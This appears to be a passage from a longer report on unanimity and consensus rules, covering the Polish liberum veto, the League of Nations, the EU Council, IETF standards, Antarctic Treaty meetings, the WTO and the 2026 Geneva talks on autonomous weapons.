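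Both of those partitions therefore passed under majority rule. Foreign powers used the veto to keep the Commonwealth from acting, but set it aside when they wanted its formal agreement.

### How much the veto explains

The strongest evidence against the veto is the Commonwealth's failure to enlarge its army. The Sejm of 1717 fixed the army at about 24,000 men, while Prussia, with far fewer people, had some 80,000 by 1740. Sejms debated a larger army through the late 1730s and the 1740s but passed nothing, so the Commonwealth fell further behind every year as its neighbours armed. During the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), neighbouring armies used the country as they pleased, and Kosińska compares the Commonwealth in that period to a patient in a coma, stable but unconscious. Russia and Prussia also paid to preserve the veto and renewed their treaties over more than forty years, which suggests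 that they, at least, thought it mattered.

Yet parliament had worked under the same principle in 1611. Between then and the 1730s the Commonwealth suffered a Cossack uprising, a Swedish invasion and a collapse in grain exports. War impoverished the lesser nobles, who became clients of a few enormously rich families that used the Sejm to fight one another. Zielińska puts much of the blame on their rivalry. Russia also decided the succession by force in 1733, which no voting rule would have prevented. Religion mattered as well. *Czynniki wyznaniowe w rozbiorach Rzeczypospolitej* (Butterwick 2024) opens with a deputy who told the Sejm in 1791 that the country's disasters came from forgetting its old promise of peace between faiths. Catherine was angry in 1764 partly because the Czartoryskis had failed to give religious dissenters political equality.

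Šapoka doubts that ending the veto earlier would have saved the state. Even when the Sejm passed a law, local assemblies might not accept it, or nobles might not carry it out. When a session broke up, the assemblies made the most urgent decisions themselves. A stronger Sejm might also have used its power to weaken the king further.

It seems the veto did not create the Commonwealth's divisions but made it easy for anyone who benefited from them to block a remedy. The remedy might not have worked, though. The Commonwealth's neighbours attacked soon after it began to recover, and they might have done the same if it had been recovering in 1740.

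### The League of Nations

The League of Nations, founded in 1920 to keep the peace after the First World War, generally required decisions to have the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, under Article 5 of its Covenant. However, a majority could settle questions of procedure, and two-thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. An abstaining member counted as absent, so states could let a decision through without supporting it.

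The most important exception was that when the Council reported on a dispute under Article 15, the votes of the states involved did not count towards unanimity. In 1925 the League's court extended this reasoning to the disputed border between Turkey and Iraq. It advised that the Council's decision had to be unanimous but that neither side's vote could prevent unanimity, because nobody should judge their own case.

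The League of Nations applied both versions of its unanimity rule after Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. The Council first acted under Article 11, which counted the parties' votes. In October it voted 13 to 1 to set a deadline for Japanese withdrawal, but the resolution had no legal force because Japan had voted against it. China then moved the dispute to Article 15, which did not count the parties' votes. In February 1933 the Assembly adopted a report against Japan over Japan's opposition, by 42 votes to 1 with Siam abstaining. Japan kept Manchuria and left the League.

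Removing the veto did not produce enforcement in 1935 either, when Italy invaded Ethiopia. Each member of the League of Nations could decide for itself that Italy had broken the Covenant, so Italy could not veto sanctions. About fifty states imposed them, but they left out oil, and governments lifted them the following summer after Italy had won. Britain and France were unwilling to risk a war with Italy. The League's worst failures happened after it had bypassed the veto, so its record is poor evidence against unanimity, though people often cite it that way.

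### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a weapon, and license and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a condition missing from an earlier American report. The authority had to be able to punish violators, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

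Baruch argued that a control scheme gives little protection if the violator can veto its own punishment. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the earlier report, thought that insisting on an end to this veto would achieve nothing except a Soviet refusal. If a great power seized the plants and began making bombs, the others would have to accept it or go to war, whatever the voting rules were. The plan was useful because a seizure would warn the other states.

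The Soviet Union countered by proposing a treaty that would ban and destroy atomic weapons first, add controls later, and keep the veto. It had reason to expect to lose votes in the United Nations, where most members sided with the United States. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

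The dispute about the veto probably did not decide the outcome. The plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were running, and it would have opened Soviet industry to foreign inspectors. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Still, the case illustrates a general problem that theorists of self-enforcing voting have described. A state that expects to be outvoted on something vital may stay out, so a body without a veto may have no authority over the state that matters most. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, can find by majority vote that a country has broken its commitments, but forcing the country to comply is up to the Security Council, where the vetoes remain.

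### Vetoes in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, has used both unanimity and majority voting. In 1965, when majority voting was about to extend to new subjects, France boycotted the Council's meetings for seven months. The boycott ended with an informal agreement that kept unanimity in use until the 1980s. Today the Council passes most laws if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the population, agree. Sanctions, tax, the admission of new members and the long-term budget still require unanimity.

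Governments have used those remaining vetoes to bargain over other matters. In 2020 Cyprus held up EU sanctions on Belarusian officials for weeks because it wanted action against Turkey, which was drilling for gas in waters that Cyprus claims. In December 2022 Hungary was blocking an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum tax on large companies while the EU considered freezing €7.5 billion in EU funds for Hungary over corruption. Hungary dropped both vetoes, and the Council froze €6.3 billion.

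In December 2023 the European Commission released about €10 billion in frozen funds to Hungary, saying that the country had made changes to its courts. The next day the prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room so that the other leaders could agree to open membership talks with Ukraine, but he blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine. The European Parliament sued the Commission over the release, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the money rewarded the court changes or was meant to win Orbán's cooperation. Orbán accepted the aid in February 2024, after other governments had prepared to provide it without Hungary.

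The EU's main sanctions on Russia lapse unless all member governments renew them every six months, so any government can demand concessions at each renewal. Hungary has had individual Russians removed from the sanctions list this way. In December 2025, over Hungary's opposition, the other governments exempted the biggest item, Russian central-bank assets, from these renewals by using an emergency power that needs only a qualified majority to keep the assets frozen indefinitely.

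The same month, leaders agreed on a €90 billion loan to Ukraine that Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic could opt out of. But the loan depended on a change to the EU budget that still needed all 27 votes. In February 2026 Hungary refused to approve the change or a new round of sanctions until Russian oil again reached it through a pipeline across Ukraine. Both measures passed in April, after the oil was flowing again and Orbán had lost an election. Orbán had been the most frequent user of the veto, but the unanimity rule remains, and moving sanctions to majority voting would itself require every government's consent.

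*The Liberum Veto: A History and a Warning* compares Hungary's conduct with that of the Polish deputies and warns that unanimity could destroy the EU and NATO as it destroyed the Commonwealth. The comparison is sound for the hold-outs and Moscow's interest in them, but weaker for the damage they do. One objection in the Council stops only one measure, as in the Sejm of 1611, and the other governments can often act without the objector. Doing so takes time, and it works better for funding, which willing governments can provide themselves, than for sanctions, which can be evaded through a country that stays out.

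### Weak unions and vetoes

All these bodies had a reason for giving their members a veto. Polish nobles distrusted their kings, the League's founders would not let foreigners outvote them on questions of war, and France walked out of the Council to keep a veto it was about to lose. The same distrust could have broken a union under any rule, so a list of failed unions with vetoes can't show how many failed because of the veto. Unions whose members could agree only on a veto might never have formed without one.

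Comparing the same body with and without a veto gives better evidence of the veto's effect. The Commonwealth's confederated Sejms, where the veto did not apply, drew their deputies from the same nobility as the ordinary ones and got far more done. But nobles formed confederations when a crisis had pushed enough of them together, or when a foreign army was standing by, so those sessions would probably have achieved more than usual even with a veto. The EU's single market calls for the same caution. Voting rules have changed too rarely without a change in members' trust or interests for the effect of the rule alone to be measured.

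## Measured effects of consensus in standards and treaty bodies

Standards committees and treaty meetings often keep the same decision rule for decades and record what happened to each proposal. Researchers can therefore compare hundreds of decisions made under one rule, which is seldom possible when studying the history of states. Members' reasons for agreeing are much harder to recover than dates and outcomes.

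### Delay in internet standards

Simcoe studied whether rivalry between private companies slowed the IETF working groups that wrote standards between 1993 and 2003, as the internet turned from a research network into a business. People from private companies made up about half of the participants in 1993 and over 80 per cent by 2001.

His model differs from a war of attrition in that designs improve while members argue and that a winner can offer concessions, such as cheap patent licences. In each round, every member spends resources to take part and may improve its own design. The member with the best design then proposes it as the standard, which is adopted only if all the others accept.

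Some delay is efficient in this model, because waiting can produce a better standard. Suppose two companies each lose 0.02 per round of delay, and each round yields one new design, equally likely to come from either company. The design's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each company's gain equals the quality of the standard they adopt. If nothing else is at stake, they should stop once they have a design of at least 0.8, which takes five rounds on average. The expected improvement from another round is then no more than 0.02.

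Suppose the winner also gains 0.1 at the loser's expense and cannot compensate it. The loser then has a second reason to wait, since the next good design may be its own. It holds out for a quality of about 0.88, which takes eight rounds. The average standard improves from 0.90 to 0.94, but the extra rounds reduce each company's net payoff from 0.80 to 0.78. If the winner could compensate the loser in full, they would stop at 0.8 again, so delay is excessive only when members have rival interests and cannot fully compensate one another.

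It is difficult to test whether rivalry between companies slows standards, because a group working on valuable technology may be slow for other reasons, such as hard engineering or an overworked chair. Simcoe used as a control group the informational and experimental papers that the IETF publishes but does not endorse. These papers go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group, but a company gains little by delaying a paper that nobody has to follow. If company participation lengthens the review of standards but not of these papers, rivalry over the standard is the likely cause.

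He measured participation by the share of commercial email domains on a group's mailing list in the year before a draft arrived, and called this share the "suit-to-beard" ratio. His main estimate compares 773 standards with 393 other documents. Each extra percentage point of company participation adds 7.8 days to the time a standard takes, relative to the other documents. Participation rose by about 30 points, so commercialisation added roughly eight months to a typical standard.

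| What Simcoe compares | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| Standards with all non-standards documents | 7.8 |
| Standards with similar non-standards documents | 6.8 |
| Standards with non-standards documents from the same working group | 5.4 |
| Same as the first row, correcting for drafts that switched category | 12.3 |
| Standards only, with no control group | 4.2 |

The eight months is how much the gap grew between the time taken by standards and by non-standards documents. In the main estimate, non-standards documents took 3.3 fewer days for each point of company participation, so standards took about 4.5 more days per point, or four and a half months over the period. Counting the full eight months as delay assumes that standards would also have sped up if nobody had fought over them.

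The fourth row deals with authors who publish a controversial standard as an informational paper instead. Simcoe inferred each draft's original purpose from words such as "must" and "shall" in its first version, because the IETF gives those words a formal meaning only in standards. The estimate rises, which suggests that such switching hides some of the delay, but also becomes much less precise.

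Two other results fit the model. Standards with an academic or non-profit author took about five months longer than predicted from the control group, probably because such authors have little to trade with large companies. The effect of company participation was strongest for standards close to users' applications, where companies were bringing out new products, and weak or absent for the well-established lower-level protocols.

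The IETF used rough consensus throughout, so the study measures how much commercial rivalry delayed standards under that rule. It can't show how much faster majority voting would have been, and it doesn't settle whether the delay harmed users. In an earlier draft of the paper, Simcoe found that later documents cited slower standards more often. The extra time may have improved those standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

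### Old and new arrangements in Antarctica

Governments manage Antarctica through the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting, where any voting member present can block a substantive decision. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (Van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) combines a model of this rule with records going back to 1991 to study which proposals get through.

In one model of consensus decisions, each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it, and the proposal passes if nobody vetoes. A member's choice depends partly on how much it favours the proposal, represented by a number h that is negative for opponents. Taking a public position lowers a member's utility, and a veto lowers it more. A veto may also damage future cooperation.

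The table uses the values from their illustration. Taking a position lowers a member's payoff by 0.5, a veto lowers it by a further 0.25, and each member gains 0.5 whenever a decision passes. A member supports the proposal if h is above 0.5. It gains −h − 1.25 by blocking instead of standing aside, and vetoes only if that gain is more than the value of the future cooperation it would lose.

| View of the proposal (h) | Future cooperation at stake | Response | Reason |
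|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | supports | Favours it enough to speak up |
| 0.3 | any | stands aside | Favours it, but not enough to speak up |
| −1 | any | stands aside | Dislikes it, but a veto costs too much |
| −2 | 1 | stands aside | Would gain by blocking, but fears the consequences |
| −2 | 0.5 | vetoes | Gains more by blocking than it loses later |

In the first four rows the proposal passes, and minutes that record only the outcome would look the same each time.

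A proposer can also ask for less. Under consensus, a proposal can be only as strict as the most reluctant member will let through. Suppose nine of ten members would let through tourism restrictions as strict as 8 on a ten-point scale, but the tenth would block anything above 3. The meeting can adopt nothing stricter than 3, and that would still be true if five more members came to share the tenth member's view. This is similar to the logic of the gridlock interval, except that a member may let through a change it dislikes.

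Van Elteren and Kleshnina then sorted 1,595 working papers that governments submitted between 1991 and 2025 by title wording, and used AI models to help extract the outcomes from meeting reports. Leaving out reports, procedural papers and others that did not fit, they compared 276 proposals to revise existing arrangements with 90 proposals for new ones. The meeting adopted 80 per cent of the revisions at the session where they were submitted, compared with 38 per cent of the new proposals.

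The meeting recorded a failure to agree on only 7 per cent of new proposals. It deferred another 30 per cent or referred them elsewhere, and agreed to 24 per cent without adopting a formal instrument. Many proposals returned at later meetings. Of all proposals that sought a formal instrument and that the researchers could follow for two more meetings, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals had produced one by the end of that period.

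The two groups differ in ways unrelated to the voting rule. Many revisions are routine, because management plans for protected areas come up for scheduled review. Every revision also concerns something that all members once accepted, so the most divisive subjects have already dropped out. Van Elteren and Kleshnina put the gap at 28 points instead of 42 (95 per cent interval 17 to 41) after adjusting for the type of site, the period and the route through the agenda. After two meetings the adjusted gap is 10 points, and two other ways of coding the outcomes give gaps of 8 and 5 points, neither clearly different from zero. The evidence that new arrangements wait longer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they fail more often.

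Another selection effect works in the opposite direction, because a government that expects a veto may not write a paper. Most of these unwritten papers would probably have proposed new arrangements, since existing plans come up for review anyway. The 38 per cent may therefore overstate how open the meeting is to new ideas.

The data also include no similar body that votes by majority, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the veto. A parliament would pass routine renewals more easily than new laws too. The difference in default outcomes still matters, because the old plan usually stays in force when a revision fails. Penguins or seals at that site then keep their protection, while those that a failed new proposal would have covered don't gain any.

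In 2022 every member of the Antarctic Treaty meeting's environmental committee except one supported special protection for emperor penguins, but the committee works by consensus and could not recommend it. In 2025 the meeting adopted a revised plan for one colony, at Amanda Bay, which China had jointly proposed while continuing to oppose species-wide protection. At the 2026 meeting China again called species-wide protection premature, Russia supported China's position, and members agreed to keep discussing the matter.

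Narrowing a proposal sometimes secures consensus. The commission that manages Southern Ocean fisheries, which also decides by consensus, first considered a protected area in the Ross Sea in 2012 and adopted it in 2016, after changes to address China's concerns and then Russia's. Proposers of a similar plan off East Antarctica cut it from seven areas to three, but the commission had still not adopted it as of 2025.

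Suppose two members in the model take turns proposing. Each proposal benefits the proposer by as much as the other member loses, a member that vetoes loses 0.5, and the next round counts for 0.8 as much as the current one. A member considering only the current round would veto any proposal that made it lose more than 0.5. If a veto would end all serious cooperation, the same member would accept losses as large as 0.9, because its own turn to propose comes next. But the threat is hard to carry out. During the breakdown, a proposer could offer something with a loss of 0.4, which the other member would accept and which is better than no agreement. The members can then expect cooperation to resume, so the threat no longer deters vetoes. The permanent collapse in Maggi and Morelli's model has the same weakness.

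### Why silence is not agreement

If minutes record only that decisions passed, the share on which at least one member stood aside could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. More detailed minutes narrow that range. If a researcher examined 100 adopted decisions and found evidence that someone stood aside on 10 and that everyone actively supported another 15, the share would be between 10 and 85 per cent. An objection to an earlier draft doesn't show that the objector stood aside, because the final text may have satisfied them.

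Van Elteren and Kleshnina cite research by Novak which found that European ministers sometimes avoid recording their opposition so that voters at home won't blame them for losing. Counting recorded objections in the EU Council would therefore underestimate disagreement. It would also leave out proposals that the chair never put forward because a government had objected in private.

Measures adopted by consensus may also fail to take effect. The Antarctic Treaty members adopted measures by consensus on insurance for tourist operators in 2004, liability for environmental damage in 2005 and landings by cruise passengers in 2009. None has entered into force, because some of the governments that must approve them have not done so. A member that had reservations but did not object at the meeting can still delay a measure by not approving it, although the records do not show whether that is why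 these three stalled.

Computer simulations by van Elteren and Kleshnina show how frequent agreement can hide fragility. They trained pairs of learning programs to make and answer proposals over two million rounds. In one setting with a long expected future, proposals passed in 95 per cent of the final rounds, but only 0.3 per cent of the pairs had learned rules that neither side could improve on in every situation, including those that seldom arose. The programs rarely disagreed, so they had little practice with disputes. This result is an extreme, since with more optimistic starting expectations, agreement fell to 77 per cent and the share of pairs with such rules rose to nearly 40 per cent. Van Elteren and Kleshnina did not fit the simulations to any real institution.

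The opacity of consensus may be part of its appeal. Gould (2016) coded the decision rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus, which she interprets as a move towards greater opacity.

### Power behind consensus in world trade

Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) is a study of consensus at the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, where every member had an equal formal right to object. He found that members respected this equality when bargaining to launch rounds of trade talks, but that large members used their economic power in the bargaining that closed the rounds and produced binding law, which he calls an invisible weighting of the process. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda, and results could favour them heavily or even leave other members worse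 off.

Richard Steinberg's "In the Shadow of Law or Power?" describes consensus in the GATT and WTO as "organized hypocrisy", in which members keep the principle of equality while outcomes follow power. Powerful members had a reason to keep the rule because they learned from discussions under consensus what other members would accept, which helped them draft proposals.

At the end of the Uruguay Round in 1994, the United States and the European Community used the default outcome to pressure other countries to agree. Countries could join the new WTO only by accepting almost the whole package of agreements, including rules on intellectual property that many developing countries had resisted. The United States and the European Community then left the old trade agreement, so a country that held out would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Its veto therefore gave it very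 little leverage. A count of objections in the final sessions would have suggested near-universal support despite this pressure.

A large member can also use the veto itself, as the United States does in blocking appointments to the Appellate Body. Early in the blockade, AFP's *WTO chief urges US to avoid paralysing trade system* (2018) reported that American officials complained that WTO rulings unfairly favoured developing countries such as China. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, made the group's 102nd request to begin filling the seats, according to the WTO's meeting summary, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the judges had created obligations that members never agreed to. It had listed 56 examples at the previous month's meeting.

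At the same meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on new American tariffs. The United States objected, but it could only delay the panel. If Brazil repeats the request at a later meeting, it will succeed under the same reversed consensus that members apply to rulings. The United States therefore had an absolute veto over one item that day and a temporary one over another. Because the members and their distrust of one another were the same for both items, this comparison tests the effect of the default outcome more fairly than most historical comparisons do, although the two requests were for different things.

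The count of 102 refusals can also mislead, because it records one veto that the other members keep challenging. The total would be lower if Colombia's group had asked less often. A better measure of the damage would be the number of disputes in which the losing side avoided a final ruling. Some members have reduced that number by agreeing to settle appeals among themselves through arbitration, which the United States cannot block.

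### Comparing organisations

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites a count by Blake and Payton of 266 organisations in 2004. About 35 per cent decided by unanimity or consensus, 44 per cent by majority voting and 18 per cent by weighted voting.

Sommerer and colleagues tested whether organisations make more decisions under majority voting. They collected the decisions of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011 and scored how far each had moved from national vetoes towards majority voting. They compared each organisation's output with its own past average, because some organisations, such as the European Union, do more than others, such as the International Whaling Commission. They also adjusted for factors including membership, staff and how similarly the members vote at the United Nations.

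More majority voting was associated with higher output in the long run. A rise in the majority-voting score from 0.12 (the lower quartile of the sample) to 0.37 (the upper quartile) went with a rise of 0.14 in the output index. The index is logarithmic, so this is not a 14 per cent increase. For comparison, the EU's index rose by 0.04, or about 120 more decisions, between 2010 and 2011, after the Lisbon Treaty had extended majority voting.

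Sommerer and colleagues found that majority voting had no clear effect on average over a few years. Where organisations had recently extended it, output rose if they already used it widely and fell if they had mostly relied on consensus. Members used to consensus may need time to accept being outvoted, or may refuse to allow a vote.

Giving outsiders such as companies, campaign groups and scientists greater access was associated with more output in organisations where majority voting was common, and with less in those where every government kept a veto. Sommerer and colleagues suggest this is because a government with a veto can block whatever the outsiders contribute.

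These findings support the theory that vetoes slow decisions, but they don't prove it. As with the single market, governments may give up a veto when they already expect to agree, and similar voting at the United Nations is a crude measure of that expectation. The study also counts a minor resolution and a major law as one decision each, and it scores rules as written, not as practiced. In the EU Council, governments often settle by consensus even where the treaty allows a vote. A government that expects to lose has reason to bargain for changes instead, so majority voting can speed up decisions even when no vote is held.

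### The difficulty of observing capture

Researchers can measure delay from dates, but to identify capture they need evidence of whom a member is serving. A paid objector and a sincere one can raise the same technical point, and a captured member who stays silent leaves no trace. Historians can connect foreign money to broken sessions of the Polish Sejm, but even there the deputies gave other reasons for breaking them.

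Lall (2017), in *Beyond institutional design*, assembled the first quantitative data on the performance of international organisations. He argues that the main obstacle to good performance is governments using the organisations for narrow national interests, more than officials pursuing their own agendas. According to Sommerer and colleagues, Lall also found that performance improves with an organisation's independence in practice, and that independence on paper isn't enough. This is evidence that members bend organisations to their own ends, but not that anyone secretly controls a member's vote.

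Weyrauch and Winzen, in *Internet fragmentation, political structuring, and organizational concentration in transnational engineering networks*, mapped who wrote IETF documents with whom over four decades. They found little sign that engineers were splitting along political lines, but by 2018 six companies supplied more than 40 per cent of the authors. This concentration gives those companies an opportunity to control drafting, but it doesn't prove that they use it, since large companies employ many of the engineers who understand the protocols, and other participants can still object. A stronger test would check whether drafts from the six companies moved further towards their sponsors' commercial interests than other drafts did.

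Delay also cannot be used to measure capture. In Simcoe's data, company participation slowed the working groups because companies wanted different things. If one company had completely captured a group, it would have faced no opposition, and the group might have finished its standards unusually fast.

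## Talks on autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are the clearest case in AI governance of one government holding up something that most of the others wanted. Members who silently stand aside are hard to count, but the main objector in these talks spoke repeatedly, and several news outlets reported this.

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Governments discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty's limits are in five protocols, on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's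 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

Governments adopted the convention by consensus, and Article 8 requires them to adopt any new protocol "in the same manner". Amendments also need consensus, so a majority can't vote to drop the rule. In practice the parties also use consensus for agendas, mandates and final reports.

A new protocol binds only the parties that separately accept it, and it enters into force once 20 have done so. Russia could let a protocol on autonomous weapons pass without being bound by it, much as India could have let other WTO members go ahead with their investment agreement. But a government may still want to block a treaty it doesn't intend to join, because if a hundred countries renounce a weapon, it becomes harder to sell, to buy parts for and to use alongside allies.

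### Thirteen years of mandates

The parties first took up the subject in 2013, when they asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Three such meetings followed, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all of them. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles.

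At the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many of the parties, including Austria and New Zealand, called for a total ban. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* reports that the conference ended without a conclusive agreement. But the parties renewed the expert group and instructed it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they changed this to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing for other governments by the Dutch Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this "a carefully crafted formula". It let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty.

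Russia also used the consensus rule on matters of procedure. In 2022, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, it complained of discriminatory barriers to its participation and blocked basic procedural decisions for two days. The Brazilian chair then moved the session to an informal format, which allowed discussion to start but ended the live streaming. The whole 2023 annual meeting took place informally after Russia objected to observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The same happened in 2024, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, as Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, and its president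 had been nominated on the understanding that it would be short.

These accounts come from groups that campaign for a treaty, but they agree with one another and describe public events. A veto over procedure also gives a state more leverage than a veto over the final text, because a state that can stop a meeting from opening can make demands before anyone has discussed the substance. The League of Nations avoided this by letting a majority settle procedural questions.

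The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) still produced a draft, *Rolling text* (2025). It lists passages on which the group had provisionally agreed, including a working description of the weapons. It opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any government could therefore withdraw its agreement to one passage because it disliked another.

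According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during a one-week session in 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the convention's 128 parties among them.

The group's three-year mandate ended on 4 September with a final report. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that day that diplomats doubted there would be an agreement, but the group did adopt its report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey made its consent conditional, saying it was ready to join the consensus only on a "clear understanding" of its own about the draft elements. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had already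 weakened the report.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group's mandate was running out, so the review conference of 16–21 November 2026 had to decide what would follow it. An Irish-led group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises *Guardian* reporting. The other proposal allowed until 2028.

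*Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rest of the week. According to Løvold, a clear majority early in the week backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. The table shows how the text then changed, based on Løvold's description.

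| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate by 2028 | a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate", or "consider and formulate" | a "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol", mainly restating existing law |
| Friday night | negotiate | a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
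| Saturday, about 2:00 | negotiate by consensus | an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | elaborate by consensus | an instrument |

Nobody seemed sure what a "framework protocol" was, since the convention is already a framework with protocols. By 2:00 the text no longer included a promise of a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both had been removed by 3:30. The conference ended just before 5:00 on Saturday, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*.

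Most of this sequence comes from Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for binding rules, and the final drafting took place behind closed doors. Other reports support the starting point and the result. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, quotes a Friday draft that would have states "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", which is close to Løvold's version of that afternoon's text. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, confirms that states finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Løvold is the only source for the exact times, the order of the Friday-night changes and Russia's objection to particular words. Løvold is also the only source for the claim, passed on as hearsay from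 the corridors, that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept negotiations of any kind.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that states put off deciding whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. If the group recommends a protocol, the parties will again need consensus to adopt it.

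### What the governments wanted

Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited its own earlier working paper, which asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Reuters lists Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

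Reports differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold and Jurist hold it responsible alongside Russia, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, describes Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering while American delegates looked for a statement everyone could accept. Reuters gives some independent support for the filibustering claim, having seen Russia repeatedly take the floor on the last day with objections and minor amendments. The accounts are compatible if the United States opposed a binding commitment but would accept a weaker mandate. Its opposition would then have helped Russia even if American delegates did not stall, because the pro-treaty states had to satisfy two powerful governments instead of one.

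Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the other side, and had proposed treaty negotiations before the meeting. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. The positions of France and Germany are less clear. The website's October summary of the *Guardian* lists them among the 50 states calling for a strict negotiating mandate, but its November summary lists them among those resisting a new law. They may have changed position under pressure, or the later summary may have grouped together governments with different views.

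Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told Reuters that the blocking states were "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". This is an accusation of capture, but the coverage of the conference contains no evidence for it. Russia's own military interests are enough to explain its conduct, since it is fighting a war in which both sides use drones and AI, and states want vetoes to protect such interests.

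### What the rule changed

Løvold calls the last days a "masterclass" in how consensus turns broad support into a lowest common denominator. The changes to the text fit that description, since the pro-treaty states made one concession after another.

The default outcome also weakened the bargaining position of governments that wanted talks to continue. The old mandate was expiring, so a failure to agree would have left the convention with no process on autonomous weapons. Russia could accept that, but many other states could not. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told Reuters, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands". Governments in that position can't easily veto a weak text, even though they formally have the power to.

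States can block a weak text under a consensus rule. In 2011 the United States promoted a protocol on cluster munitions that would have banned only the older ones. About 50 states refused, because many of them had already accepted a full ban under a separate treaty and feared that the new protocol would make the newer weapons look acceptable. Having that treaty as an alternative allowed them to block the text.

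Under a voting rule, the pro-treaty states would probably have had their negotiating mandate. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The campaign's headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out the second group. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up 77 per cent of its 128 parties, two votes more than a three-quarters rule would require. Some may not be parties, but if the proportion of parties among the states counted was the same as in August, about 92 are, which is still more than the 86 needed for two-thirds.

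The count may also overstate support for a treaty, because governments risk little by backing one while they expect Russia to block it. Some would examine the details more closely if their vote could bring a treaty about.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement (reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. The group's successive mandates partly support the Swiss view. In 2021 its task was to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 it was to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now it is to elaborate the instrument itself. The group has moved closer to a text, but this took five years, and "elaborate", the word Russia reportedly accepted in place of "negotiate", was already in the 2021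 mandate.

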